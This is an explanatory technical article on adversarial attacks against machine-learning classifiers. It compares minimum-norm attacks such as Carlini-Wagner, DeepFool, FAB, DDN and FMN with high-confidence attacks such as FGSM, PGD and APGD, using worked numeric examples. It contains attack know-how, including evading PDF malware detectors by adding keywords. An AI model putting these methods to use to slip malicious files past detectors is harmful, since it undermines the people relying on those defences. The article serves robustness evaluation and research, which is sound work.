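# Minimum-modification and high-confidence adversarial attacks: measuring worst-case robustness and transfer between models

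## Decision boundaries, perturbation size and the two attack goals

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The change is called a perturbation, and the procedure that computes it is called an adversarial attack. In the usual example, an attacker starts with a photograph that a network labels correctly and changes some pixel values by amounts a person would hardly notice, so that the network mislabels it. An attacker can also add innocuous keywords to a malicious PDF file until a malware detector classifies it as legitimate.

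Attacks differ in where they stop. A minimum-modification attack (also called a "minimum-norm" or "minimum-distance" attack) looks for the smallest perturbation that produces an error, so its examples end up at the edge of the wrong class. A high-confidence attack continues past that edge until the model is wrong by a required amount or the perturbation reaches the maximum allowed size. Researchers use both kinds to measure a model's worst-case robustness and to test whether the resulting examples also fool other models. Explaining why the choice of attack matters for each purpose requires a few definitions.

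### What a classifier computes

A neural network classifier takes a list of numbers and returns a class. For a greyscale image, the numbers are pixel brightnesses, so an image of 28 × 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, scale these brightnesses to between 0 and 1. The network computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, which is always the one with the highest logit.

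Suppose a network gives an image the logits 4 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 1 for "fox". Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. It depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 100 to all three would not change the probabilities. Each extra point of difference multiplies the odds between two classes by e, roughly 2.7. A lead of 2 therefore means odds of about 7 to 1, and a lead of 10 about 22,000 to 1. By then the probability is so close to 1 that a larger lead barely changes it, which is a good reason to measure confidence in logits.

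The logit margin is the logit of the wrong class minus the highest logit among the other classes. For "dog" in the example it is 2 − 4 = −2, and an attacker who wants the network to answer "dog" has to push it above zero. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the top two classes tie. If the input had two numbers, we could draw the boundary as a line or curve with one class on each side. The same definition applies to an input of 784 numbers, but the boundary is then a surface with too many dimensions to draw.

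### How big is a perturbation?

Let x be the original input, δ the perturbation and x + δ the altered input. Comparing the sizes of perturbations requires a measure, and the literature uses four, all called norms, although ℓ0 is not strictly one. In a 3 × 3 pixel image, for example, one perturbation might change a single pixel by 0.6, while another changes all nine by 0.1.

| Norm | What it measures | One pixel changed by 0.6 | Nine pixels changed by 0.1 |
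|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of changed values | 1 | 9 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the changes, ignoring sign | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The single-pixel change is the smaller of the two under ℓ0 and ℓ1 and the larger under ℓ2 and ℓ∞, so neither is smaller independently of the norm. The norm also affects what an attack looks like. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, compares the effect of ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks on images to a slight blur, and that of ℓ1 attacks to salt-and-pepper noise on a few pixels. A model can be robust to one kind of attack and vulnerable to the other.

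For images, these norms are an imperfect measure of what a person would notice, as Carlini and Wagner concede. In other domains, a norm can have a more literal meaning. If a malware detector counts how often each keyword occurs in a PDF, and the attacker can only add keywords, the ℓ1 norm is the number of keywords added. A perturbation size cannot be interpreted without its scale, since a change of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 is a change of 25.5 on the scale from 0 to 255 that image files use.

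### The two goals

An attacker wants to make the model badly wrong with a small perturbation, but these goals conflict because a larger perturbation leaves more room to make the model wrong. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) treats this as a problem with two objectives and derives two families of attack from it. Each family turns one objective into a constraint and optimises the other.

The minimum-modification problem is:

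> minimise ‖δ‖ₚ
> subject to: the predicted class of x + δ is not y, and every value of x + δ lies between 0 and 1.

Here y is the correct class and p says which norm is in use. The last condition keeps the result a valid image.

The fixed-budget problem, the commonest form of high-confidence attack, is:

> maximise L(x + δ, y)
> subject to: ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, and every value of x + δ lies between 0 and 1.

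L is a loss, a number that grows as the model does worse on the correct class, and ε is the budget, the largest perturbation the attacker may use. One choice of loss, used by Biggio and Roli, is the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the correct class, so maximising the loss maximises this logit margin. Some papers flip the sign and minimise the loss instead. *HORNET* (Wu, Cinà and colleagues, 2025), for example, minimises the model's confidence in the correct label, which has the same effect. A high-confidence attack can also fix the margin instead of the budget and look for a small perturbation that reaches a margin of κ, as one of Carlini and Wagner's attacks does.

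Both problems, as written, are untargeted because any wrong class counts as success. A targeted attack must produce a particular wrong class, such as "ostrich". Carlini and Wagner treat the untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate substitute for running a targeted attack for every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original input.

Solving the first problem gives the smallest change to each input that makes the model err. Solving the second gives the worst input within a fixed distance, which the model may still classify correctly. For a neural network, attacks are not guaranteed to solve either problem exactly. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Frontiers* that the minimum-norm problem has no closed-form solution, so in practice attacks approach it by repeated small steps. Any misclassified input they find proves that the true minimum is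 no larger than that input's distance from the original, but it could be much smaller. When a fixed-budget attack fails, there may be no adversarial example within the budget, or the search may have missed one.

Two separate groups brought these problems to neural networks in 2013, for different purposes. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wanted to understand what deep networks learn. They looked for the smallest ℓ2 change that would give an image a chosen wrong label, found one too small to see for every image they tried, and named the altered images "adversarial examples". Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017 online copy, first published in 2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, worked in computer security and were concerned with malicious PDF files. They argued that an attack should do more than just cross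 the boundary, because a defender could then defeat it by slightly adjusting the detection threshold. They therefore looked for the most confidently misclassified file within a maximum distance of the original. The minimal evasion problem is older than either paper. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, credit Lowd and Meek with posing it in 2005 for linear classifiers, such as simple spam filters. Biggio and Roli, who both worked on the PDF paper, later called it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. In their view, minimal perturbations are suited to studying a model's sensitivity and high-confidence ones to assessing its security.

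### What the attacker knows

Solving either problem directly requires access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, the main reason for making this strong assumption is to test a system against the worst adversary it could face.

An attacker without such access can build a substitute. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2019) describes a procedure in which the attacker collects similar data, trains a surrogate model on it, crafts an example against the surrogate, and tries that example on the target model, the one under attack. If the example also fools the target, it has transferred. The transfer rate is the share of examples crafted on the surrogate that also fool the target. Some papers, including *HORNET*,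 call the surrogate the "source model".

### A linear example

For a linear classifier, one can solve both problems by hand. Take an input of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the score

> g(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5,

which is positive when the classifier gives the correct class and negative when it gives the wrong one. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the inputs take any value, with no limits at 0 and 1. One can read g as the correct class's logit minus the wrong class's, so the logit margin of the wrong class is −g. The boundary is the line where g = 0.

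At the point x = (3, 4), the score is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20. The quickest way to lower it is to move against the weight vector (3, 4), whose length is √(9 + 16) = 5. Each unit of ℓ2 distance in that direction lowers the score by 5, so the boundary is 20/5 = 4 units away. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the general formula for the smallest perturbation as −g(x)/‖w‖² times the weight vector w. Here that is −20/25 × (3, 4) = (−2.4, −3.2), which moves x to (0.6, 0.8), where the score is 0.

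An attacker who wants a margin of 10 on the wrong side must lower the score from 20 to −10, which takes (20 + 10)/5 = 6 units.

| ℓ2 distance moved | Point reached | Score g | Probability of the wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 4) | 20 | 0.000000002 |
| 2 | (1.8, 2.4) | 10 | 0.00005 |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0.5 |
| 6 | (−0.6, −0.8) | −10 | 0.99995 |

At 4 units the two classes tie, so the attacker needs a slightly larger perturbation to cause an error. *DeepFool* therefore lengthens the final perturbation by 2%. In this example, that makes it 4.08 units long and gives a score of −0.4, with a probability of about 0.6 for the wrong class.

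A fixed-budget attack moves along the same line and differs only in its stopping rule. With a budget of ε, the largest margin it can reach is 5ε − 20. At ε = 3 it fails because the score is still 5. At ε = 6 it reaches the margin of 10 in the last row.

The first 4 units are determined by the classifier, the input and the choice of norm. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues define this distance as the robustness of the classifier at that point. The other 2 units depend on the margin the attacker chooses, and nothing in the classifier makes 10 a better choice than 3 or 30.

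The perturbation needed to reach a given logit margin also depends on the scale of the logits, which has no effect on the classifier's decisions. Doubling the score gives g(x) = 6x₁ + 8x₂ − 10. The boundary and every input's label stay the same, and the nearest boundary point is still 40/10 = 4 units away. But reaching a margin of 10 now takes a perturbation of (40 + 10)/10 = 5 units instead of 6. A logit margin therefore indicates how far past the boundary an example lies only in relation to the scale of the model's logits.

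The distance to the boundary also depends on the norm. ℓ∞ counts only the largest change to any input, so the attacker can change both inputs by the same amount, and the nearest boundary point is 20/(3 + 4), or about 2.86, away. ℓ1 adds the changes together, so the attacker does best to change only the input with the larger weight. Lowering x₂ by 5 reaches the boundary, at a distance of 5. Biggio and colleagues saw this pattern in their attack on linear PDF detectors. The attack kept adding the keyword with the most useful weight until its count reached the permitted maximum, then moved on to the next keyword.

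Unlike a linear classifier, a neural network has curved decision boundaries, so a weight vector no longer gives the direction to the nearest boundary point. According to *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023), the smallest ℓ2 perturbation still ends on the boundary and meets it at a right angle, and going only part of the way along it should leave the label unchanged. But no formula gives the nearest boundary point, so an attack has to search for it.

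## How attacks search for the smallest misclassified change

Many neural networks consist largely of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network is linear within each of a very large number of regions, but each region has its own weight vector, and the nearest boundary point could lie in any of them. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, describe the problem of finding that point as non-convex and NP-hard. "Non-convex" means that a search can settle on a local minimum, a point that no small move improves, while a better one exists elsewhere. "NP-hard" means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as the network grows. Exact solvers exist for some networks, but they need too much computation for large ones.

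Attacks therefore search using gradients. The gradient of a score lists, for each input value, the rate at which the score rises as that value rises. For a linear classifier this is the weight vector, but for a neural network it has to be recomputed at each point. A forward pass through the network gives the logits, and a backward pass gives the gradient. Scionis and colleagues count each forward or backward pass as one query, while other papers count only forward passes or only gradients, so query counts from different papers are not always comparable.

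### Penalty methods

Gradient methods cannot work directly with the condition that the label must change, because a label stays constant and then jumps. A penalty method replaces the condition with a cost for not yet having succeeded. Szegedy and colleagues did this in 2013, and the best-known version is the ℓ2 attack by Carlini and Wagner. For a target class t, it solves:

> minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)
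> where f = max(highest logit among the other classes − logit of t, 0).

The term f is the amount by which the target class's score falls below the highest score among the other classes, and it is zero once the target's score is at least as high. This is the κ = 0 form of the attack, which requires no further margin. The constant c sets the weight of misclassification relative to distance.

The linear example from the previous section shows why c is hard to choose. The score starts at 20 and falls by 5 for each unit moved, so up to the boundary at d = 4, the search minimizes d² + c(20 − 5d), which is lowest at d = 2.5c. With c = 1, the search stops 2.5 units away, where the label is still correct. It reaches the boundary only when c is at least 1.6. Doubling all the logits would halve that threshold, and doubling the distance to the boundary would double it, so no single value of c suits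 every model and input. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, found that the best c for images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵.

A very large c would do no harm in the linear example, but in a neural network it makes the first steps go wherever f falls fastest, almost regardless of distance, so the search ends at a part of the boundary farther from the input than necessary. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and that above 1 it always succeeded but with larger perturbations. They therefore use a binary search, which runs the whole optimisation for one value of c, then tries a larger value after a failure or a smaller one after a success. They ran 20 of these optimisations per input, each with 10,000 gradient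 steps.

The choice of f also affects the results. Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst. Losses based on probabilities did badly because softmax is almost flat where the model's confidence is very high. For one of these losses, the average gradient was 2⁻²⁰ around the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search is therefore about half a million times too large when the search reaches that example. Logit differences change at a much steadier rate along the way.

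The pixels also have to stay between 0 and 1. The attack ensures this by changing an unrestricted number w for each pixel and setting the pixel to ½(tanh(w) + 1), which is always valid because tanh lies between −1 and 1. Clipping each pixel after every step can interfere with optimisers that carry momentum over from earlier steps, although with the best choice of f the two methods gave perturbations of nearly the same size.

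Image files store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so an attack's output must be rounded. Rounding matters more for minimum-modification attacks than for others because their examples barely cross the decision boundary, and rounding can easily move them back. Carlini and Wagner round at the end and, if the image is no longer misclassified, change one pixel value at a time until it is. They report that this repair never failed.

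Carlini and Wagner's ℓ∞ attack needed a different penalty on distance. The ℓ∞ norm depends only on the largest change, so its gradient is zero for a second pixel that has changed almost as much, and the search can swing back and forth between the two. The attack instead penalises every change above a threshold τ and lowers τ by 10% whenever all the changes are below it.

The search can still get stuck in local minima, so Carlini and Wagner restart it from several random points near the original image. The main drawback is the amount of computation required. Even with nine values of c and early stopping, Rony and colleagues counted 54,007 gradient computations on MNIST, and attacking 1,000 ImageNet photographs took more than 35 hours. When they allowed only 100 iterations, the average ImageNet perturbation grew from 0.47 to 0.99 with one fixed c, and to 1.58 when they split the iterations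 among four values of c.

### Jumping to an estimated boundary

*DeepFool*, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, does not use the constant c. It replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point, uses the formula for linear classifiers to move to the estimated boundary, and repeats from there until the label changes. With more than two classes, it estimates the distance to each rival class by dividing the gap between the two logits by the length of the gap's gradient, then moves towards the closest class.

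A curved boundary shows what can go wrong. Take the score

> g(x) = 3 − x₁ − x₂²/2,

again positive where the classifier is right, and start at (0, 1), where g = 2.5. Moving in the direction (1, 1) lowers the score fastest, at a rate of √2 per unit, so the estimated distance is 2.5/√2, or about 1.77. The jump lands at (1.25, 2.25). The score there is −0.78, so the label has changed and *DeepFool* stops. But the nearest boundary point is close to (0.55, 2.21), only 1.33 away. The first estimate pointed in the wrong direction, and nothing in the method goes back to correct it.

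Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledged that the procedure is greedy and may not find the smallest perturbation, but they reported that it usually took fewer than three iterations and gave slightly smaller perturbations than the method of Szegedy and colleagues. Rony and colleagues later ran it for up to 100 iterations on their MNIST network. It found an adversarial example for only 75.4% of images, while the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on all of them.

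Croce and Hein's attack, FAB, keeps the linear approximation but biases each step towards the original input. In each round it finds two points on the estimated boundary, the one nearest to the current point and the one nearest to the original, and moves to a weighted average of them. If the result is misclassified, FAB records it, moves a tenth of the way back towards the original and starts another round. At the end it searches the line between the best example and the original for a closer boundary crossing.

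In the curved example, FAB's first round gives the same point as *DeepFool*, since the current point is still the original. The published attack also overshoots each jump by a few per cent, which this calculation leaves out. Going a tenth of the way back toward the original leads to (1.125, 2.125). On the new boundary estimated there, the point nearest to the current point is (1.06, 1.98), and the point nearest to the original is (0.57, 2.21). With a weight of 0.1 on the second, FAB moves to (1.01, 2.00), which is still misclassified and lies 1.42 from the original, down from 1.77.

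Moving all the way to (0.57, 2.21) would have been even better here, but the approximation is reliable only near the point where FAB computed it. On a more irregular boundary, a long move could end far from where the approximation predicts. Croce and Hein therefore cap the weight at 0.1 for both MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

FAB has no step size to tune, and multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves its path unchanged, because the score and its gradient scale by the same factor. Each iteration takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The backward pass computes a gradient for every class, which takes a lot of computation with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so Croce and Hein also offer a version that targets one likely class at a time.

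FAB can still end in a poor local minimum, so Croce and Hein use up to 100 random restarts to reduce the risk. In *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) saw how much this can matter under the ℓ1 norm when they tested FAB on an MNIST network trained on adversarial examples (a defence called adversarial training). FAB's median perturbation was 3.08 when they kept the best of many runs and settings for each image, and 225.7 when they used one setting for all images.

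### Following the boundary from the far side

Both families so far begin at the original input, where the network may be so confident that the gradient carries little information. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, instead start from an input that the network already assigns to another class, such as the closest differently classified image in the dataset. Their attack uses up to ten steps of binary search to find where the line from that input to the original crosses the boundary, then moves along the boundary towards the original.

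At each step, the attack uses the gradient of the logit difference to approximate the nearby boundary as flat. It then solves a small optimisation problem to find the step that ends closest to the original image while staying on this estimated boundary, keeping the pixels valid and not exceeding a set length. The length limit defines a "trust region", the area in which the flat approximation should hold. It serves the same purpose as FAB's cap on the weight.

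Since the attack always stays near the boundary, where the top two classes have almost equal scores, its gradients tend to be informative. Brendel and colleagues found that the ℓ2 version came close to its final result after about 10 to 20 queries, while the Carlini-Wagner attack often needed several hundred. It was also less sensitive to poor settings. Its performance fell by less than 15% when the trust region was 100 times larger or smaller than the best value. For the Carlini-Wagner attack, a step size wrong by a factor of 10 reduced performance by almost 50%, and larger errors stopped it from working.

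Those tests covered ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and the result does not extend to every norm. When Pintor and colleagues ran the ℓ0 version on the adversarially trained MNIST network, the median number of changed pixels was 8 with the best settings for each image and 152 when all images shared the same settings. The attack also needs a misclassified input to start from, and different starts can lead to different parts of the boundary. Each step involves an optimisation that takes time, so a low query count does not guarantee a short running time. In targeted ℓ2 attacks on an undefended MNIST network, Pintor and colleagues measured 26 milliseconds per query, compared with about 4 for the Carlini-Wagner attack.

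### Adjusting the budget after each step

Finding the worst input within a fixed distance is easier than finding the closest error, because an attacker can enforce a distance limit by scaling the perturbation down. Rony and colleagues used this observation in an attack called DDN ("decoupled direction and norm"). Each iteration takes a step that makes the model do worse, then rescales the perturbation to length ε. If the previous point was misclassified, ε shrinks by 5%; otherwise it grows by 5%. One decrease and one increase together multiply ε by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so ε slowly shrinks even when the attack alternates between success and failure.

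DDN also differs from the Carlini-Wagner attack in rounding the image to 256 brightness levels in every iteration. The 5% figure also reflects this rounding. The smallest possible change to an image file is one pixel by 1/255, and 100 decreases of 5% reduce ε from 1 to about 0.006, small enough to find such a change if it causes a misclassification.

On MNIST, DDN used 100 gradient computations per image and found perturbations with an average size of 1.46, within 5% of the 1.40 that the Carlini-Wagner attack reached with 54,007 computations. On ImageNet, DDN took less than ten minutes for 1,000 images and found smaller perturbations than the Carlini-Wagner attack, but it failed on 0.4% of the images until it was given 300 iterations.

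Pintor and colleagues extended the idea to the ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms in the fast minimum-norm (FMN) attack. FMN rescales a perturbation only if it is larger than ε, because forcing smaller perturbations up to size ε makes nearby points harder to explore, especially when the changes are sparse. It also replaces DDN's probability-based loss with one based on logit differences. Until FMN first finds a misclassified point, it sets ε to the current perturbation's size plus an estimate of the remaining distance to the decision boundary, calculated as in *DeepFool*. It then shrinks ε by a fraction γ after each success and enlarges it by the same fraction after each failure.

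The table shows five updates on the curved example, starting from (0, 1), where the true minimum is 1.332. The gradient step length stays at 1 and γ stays at 0.05, whereas the real attack reduces both over time.

| Update | Change to the budget | ε | Point reached | Score g | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | estimated from the gradient | 1.768 | (0.71, 1.71) | 0.84 | correct |
| 2 | estimated again | 1.422 | (0.87, 2.13) | −0.13 | wrong |
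| 3 | shrinks by 5% | 1.351 | (0.73, 2.14) | −0.02 | wrong |
| 4 | shrinks by 5% | 1.284 | (0.63, 2.12) | 0.13 | correct |
| 5 | grows by 5% | 1.348 | (0.62, 2.19) | −0.03 | wrong |

In the first update, the budget allows 1.77 units, but the step is only 1 unit long. The second step takes the point 1.98 units from the start, and FMN scales it back to 1.422. The fourth update cannot succeed because no misclassified point lies within 1.284 of the start. FMN then enlarges ε, as it does after any failure. By the fifth update, the perturbation has turned towards the nearest boundary point, and it succeeds at a slightly smaller distance than in the third, about 1% above the true minimum. With γ fixed at 0.05, ε would keep crossing the boundary in steps of that size, so FMN reduces γ to 0.0001 by the end of the run.

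Pintor and colleagues say that FMN rarely needs more than 100 steps, and for most of their models it came within 10% of its final result sooner than that. The defended MNIST networks were harder. Under ℓ1, FMN took 363 queries on one and 631 on another to get that close, counting forward passes. On the second of these, FMN's median ℓ2 perturbation was 0.94, while DDN's was 0.79. Pintor and colleagues suggest that noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images hindered FMN's first steps. FMN can optionally start from an already misclassified input, which can help.

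### Changing only a few values

The ℓ0 norm is difficult for gradient methods because it counts changed pixels. Reducing a pixel's change from 0.3 to 0.2 leaves the count the same, so the count's gradient is zero almost everywhere and doesn't show which pixels to restore. Carlini and Wagner instead eliminate pixels one at a time. They run their ℓ2 attack with every pixel available, restore the pixel whose change contributes least to the misclassification, exclude it from later runs, and repeat until the ℓ2 attack fails. The procedure can't shrink the remaining set further, but a smaller set might exist because excluded pixels never return. FMN keeps the ε largest changes and sets the others to zero.

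*σ-zero* (2024) replaces the count of changed pixels with a smooth approximation that has a useful gradient. One such function, δ²/(δ² + σ), is 0 for an unchanged pixel and close to 1 for a large change. With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.1 counts as 0.91 of a pixel and a change of 0.01 as 0.09, so shrinking a change gradually lowers the approximate count. The attack alternates between lowering the loss until the input is misclassified and lowering the approximate count until the input is classified correctly again. Because tiny changes add little to the approximate count, it can be low even when many pixels have changed.

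Attacks under the ℓ1 norm tend to make large changes to a few pixels, as in the linear example. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested how much the attacks' success depends on this concentration. They kept the total ℓ1 budget and added a cap on the change to any single value, then ran FMN and two fixed-budget attacks, APGD-ℓ1 and SLIDE, on six normally trained image classifiers. For each of the 18 combinations of attack and classifier, they looked for the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the attack's original success.

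A cap of 32/255 or less was enough in every case, and the attacks retained a median of 97% of their success. That median is high partly because of how the caps were chosen, so the tightness of the caps is more informative. For FMN on one CIFAR-10 network, success fell only from 96.0% to 92.3% when no value could change by more than 16/255. Across the 18 combinations, the median largest change fell by 80%, and the perturbations spread over nearly three times as many values, by a measure that gives large changes more weight. Adversarially trained models varied more, and no single cap suited all of them.

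Shirian and colleagues applied the cap after every step, so that the search could move the lost change to other pixels. Clipping the perturbation only after the search finished lowered the success rate by as much as 88 percentage points. An example at the boundary has little margin to lose, so clipping it causes the same problem as rounding, on a larger scale.

### Why every answer is an upper bound

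Every solver described here returns only an upper bound on the true smallest distance, because the search may have missed a closer misclassified input. Proving a lower bound requires a different kind of method. Scionis and colleagues point out that an attack's output doesn't show how far it is above the minimum.

Attacks can differ widely in the smallest perturbation they find. When Brendel and colleagues tested the adversarially trained MNIST network, the Carlini-Wagner attack found a median ℓ2 perturbation of 3.24, while their own attack found one of 1.15. Judged by the first figure, the network would have seemed almost three times as robust as it did under the second attack. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) likewise found in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* that established attacks, including Carlini and Wagner's, could make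 networks look more robust than they were.

The capped ℓ1 attacks show that a search can miss adversarial examples that exist. Every perturbation that satisfies a cap is also allowed without it, so a perfect attack would never succeed more often with the cap. But on one ImageNet classifier, APGD-ℓ1 succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 67.25% with a cap of 4/255, so the uncapped attack must have missed adversarial examples for at least 3.75% of the images. Shirian and colleagues attribute such increases to the limited search, since the cap changes the path the optimiser takes.

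An attack can overestimate the smallest misclassified change but cannot underestimate it, so results from different attacks can be combined by keeping the smallest valid perturbation for each input. Rony and colleagues did this with the Carlini-Wagner attack, DeepFool and DDN on an adversarially trained MNIST network. The best single attack, DDN, had an average perturbation of 1.84 and failed on 0.4% of the images. Together, the three attacks succeeded on every image, with an average perturbation of 1.69.

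## How attacks push an example past the boundary

The attacks in the previous section are designed to stop as close to the decision boundary as possible. An attacker who wants a more confident error can instead fix the logit margin and minimise the perturbation, or fix the perturbation budget and maximise the loss. Researchers call the results of both methods "high-confidence" examples. *ML-LOO* (2019), a paper on detecting adversarial examples, uses both, varying the required margin for ℓ2 attacks and the budget for ℓ∞ attacks.

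### Fixing the margin

In its full version, the penalty term f in Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack, which the constant c weighs against the perturbation's size, contains the confidence parameter κ:

> f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit of class i for the altered input x′, and t is the target class. As in the κ = 0 version, the first term is the largest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit, which is the negative of the logit margin. The outer maximum now sets the lower bound of f at −κ instead of 0.

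While the margin is below κ, increasing it lowers f, so the solver can reduce the total loss by accepting a larger perturbation. With κ = 0, f stops falling at the boundary, whereas with κ = 20 it keeps falling until the target leads every other class by 20. Once the margin reaches κ, f is flat and only the distance term has a gradient, which pulls the example back towards the original. If c is large enough, the search therefore settles where the margin equals κ.

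In the linear example, the attack minimises d² + c · max(20 − 5d, −κ), where d is the distance moved. With κ = 10, it stops 6 units away for any c of at least 2.4, even 1,000, because beyond 6 units d² keeps growing while the max term stays at −10.

Carlini and Wagner used κ = 0 for their main results and described control over confidence as a side benefit. They raised κ only to test whether strongly misclassified examples transfer between models. *Tricking Adversarial Attacks To Fail* (2020) points out that high values of κ give examples that no longer minimise the perturbation. That is true if the goal is any misclassification, but the attack still looks for the smallest perturbation that causes misclassification by a margin of κ.

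### Fixing the budget

The simplest fixed-budget attack takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

> x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss is linear, this is the best possible move, because the ℓ∞ norm limits each pixel separately. For a linear classifier, the score falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With 784 pixels, an average absolute weight of 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the score falls by 7.84, although no pixel changes by more than 0.1.

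Using FGSM with ε = 0.25 on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues made a maxout network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images with an average confidence of 97.6%. FGSM doesn't target a confidence level, but its examples are confidently wrong because it applies the full perturbation even when a smaller one would be enough. For the remaining 10.6% of images, the full perturbation was not enough, at least in the direction FGSM used.

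That direction comes from the gradient at the original input, which can be a poor guide farther away. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, recomputes it along the way. In the version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, the attack works as follows:

1. Start at a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
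3. Move every pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the result back into the budget, which for ℓ∞ means cutting any change larger than ε back to ε, and keep the pixels between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of iterations.

*Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) describes a version of PGD that returns the perturbation with the highest loss found during the run. Iterative FGSM, an older attack, differs from PGD only in that it starts at the original input.

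The curved example from the previous section shows what repeating the step achieves. The score is again g(x) = 3 − x₁ − x₂²/2. The attack in the table omits the random start and begins at (0, 1). It uses the logit margin, −g, as the loss and takes steps of length 1 along the gradient, within an ℓ2 budget of 2.

| Step | Point reached | Distance from the original | Logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|
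| 0 | (0, 1) | 0 | −2.50 |
| 1 | (0.71, 1.71) | 1.00 | −0.84 |
| 2 | (1.21, 2.57) | 1.98 | 1.52 |
| 3 | (1.07, 2.69) | 2.00 | 1.69 |
| 4 | (0.95, 2.76) | 2.00 | 1.76 |
| 5 | (0.86, 2.81) | 2.00 | 1.80 |

The label changes at the second step, but the attack continues. From the third step, each step takes the point outside the budget and the projection brings it back, so the point slides along the edge towards (0.65, 2.89), where the margin reaches its maximum of 1.83. A single step of length 2 along the first gradient would have reached a margin of only 1.33.

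A neural network's loss can have many local maxima within the budget. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five test images. The final losses were tightly clustered, even though the maxima were far apart. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find a much higher loss, but acknowledged that isolated higher maxima could exist. The highest loss an attack finds is only a lower bound on the highest loss within the budget.

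### Choosing the step size automatically

In Mądry and colleagues' runs, the loss rose quickly and then levelled off. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) found the same pattern in 20-step runs. A badly chosen step size can cause a plateau that looks like a maximum. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that PGD with a fixed step size tended to level off at losses below those a better search could reach, even after 1,000 iterations.

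Their alternative, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with a step size of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole ℓ∞ budget in one move. Each update combines 75% of the new step with 25% of the previous move, as momentum. In a run of 100 iterations, APGD checks its progress after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. After halving, it returns to the best point found so far and searches more finely around it.

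APGD explores the budget in its long first stage and refines the result in the later ones. When it has more iterations, its loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher. Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models when the loss was cross-entropy. On most of the others, an extreme fixed step size of 2ε worked best because the defence distorted the gradients.

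### When the loss stops giving directions

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class. Its gradient with respect to the logits is the list of class probabilities, with 1 subtracted from the correct class's entry. *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues) gives an example with logits of 1, 0.2 and −1.2, where the first class is correct. The probabilities are 0.64, 0.29 and 0.07, so the cross-entropy gradient is (−0.36, 0.29, 0.07). The logit margin's gradient is (−1, 1, 0), which points toward lowering the correct logit and raising its nearest rival.

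If all three logits are ten times larger, the correct class has a probability of 0.9997. The first two entries of the cross-entropy gradient shrink to about −0.0003 and 0.0003, and the third is almost zero. The margin's gradient is still (−1, 1, 0).

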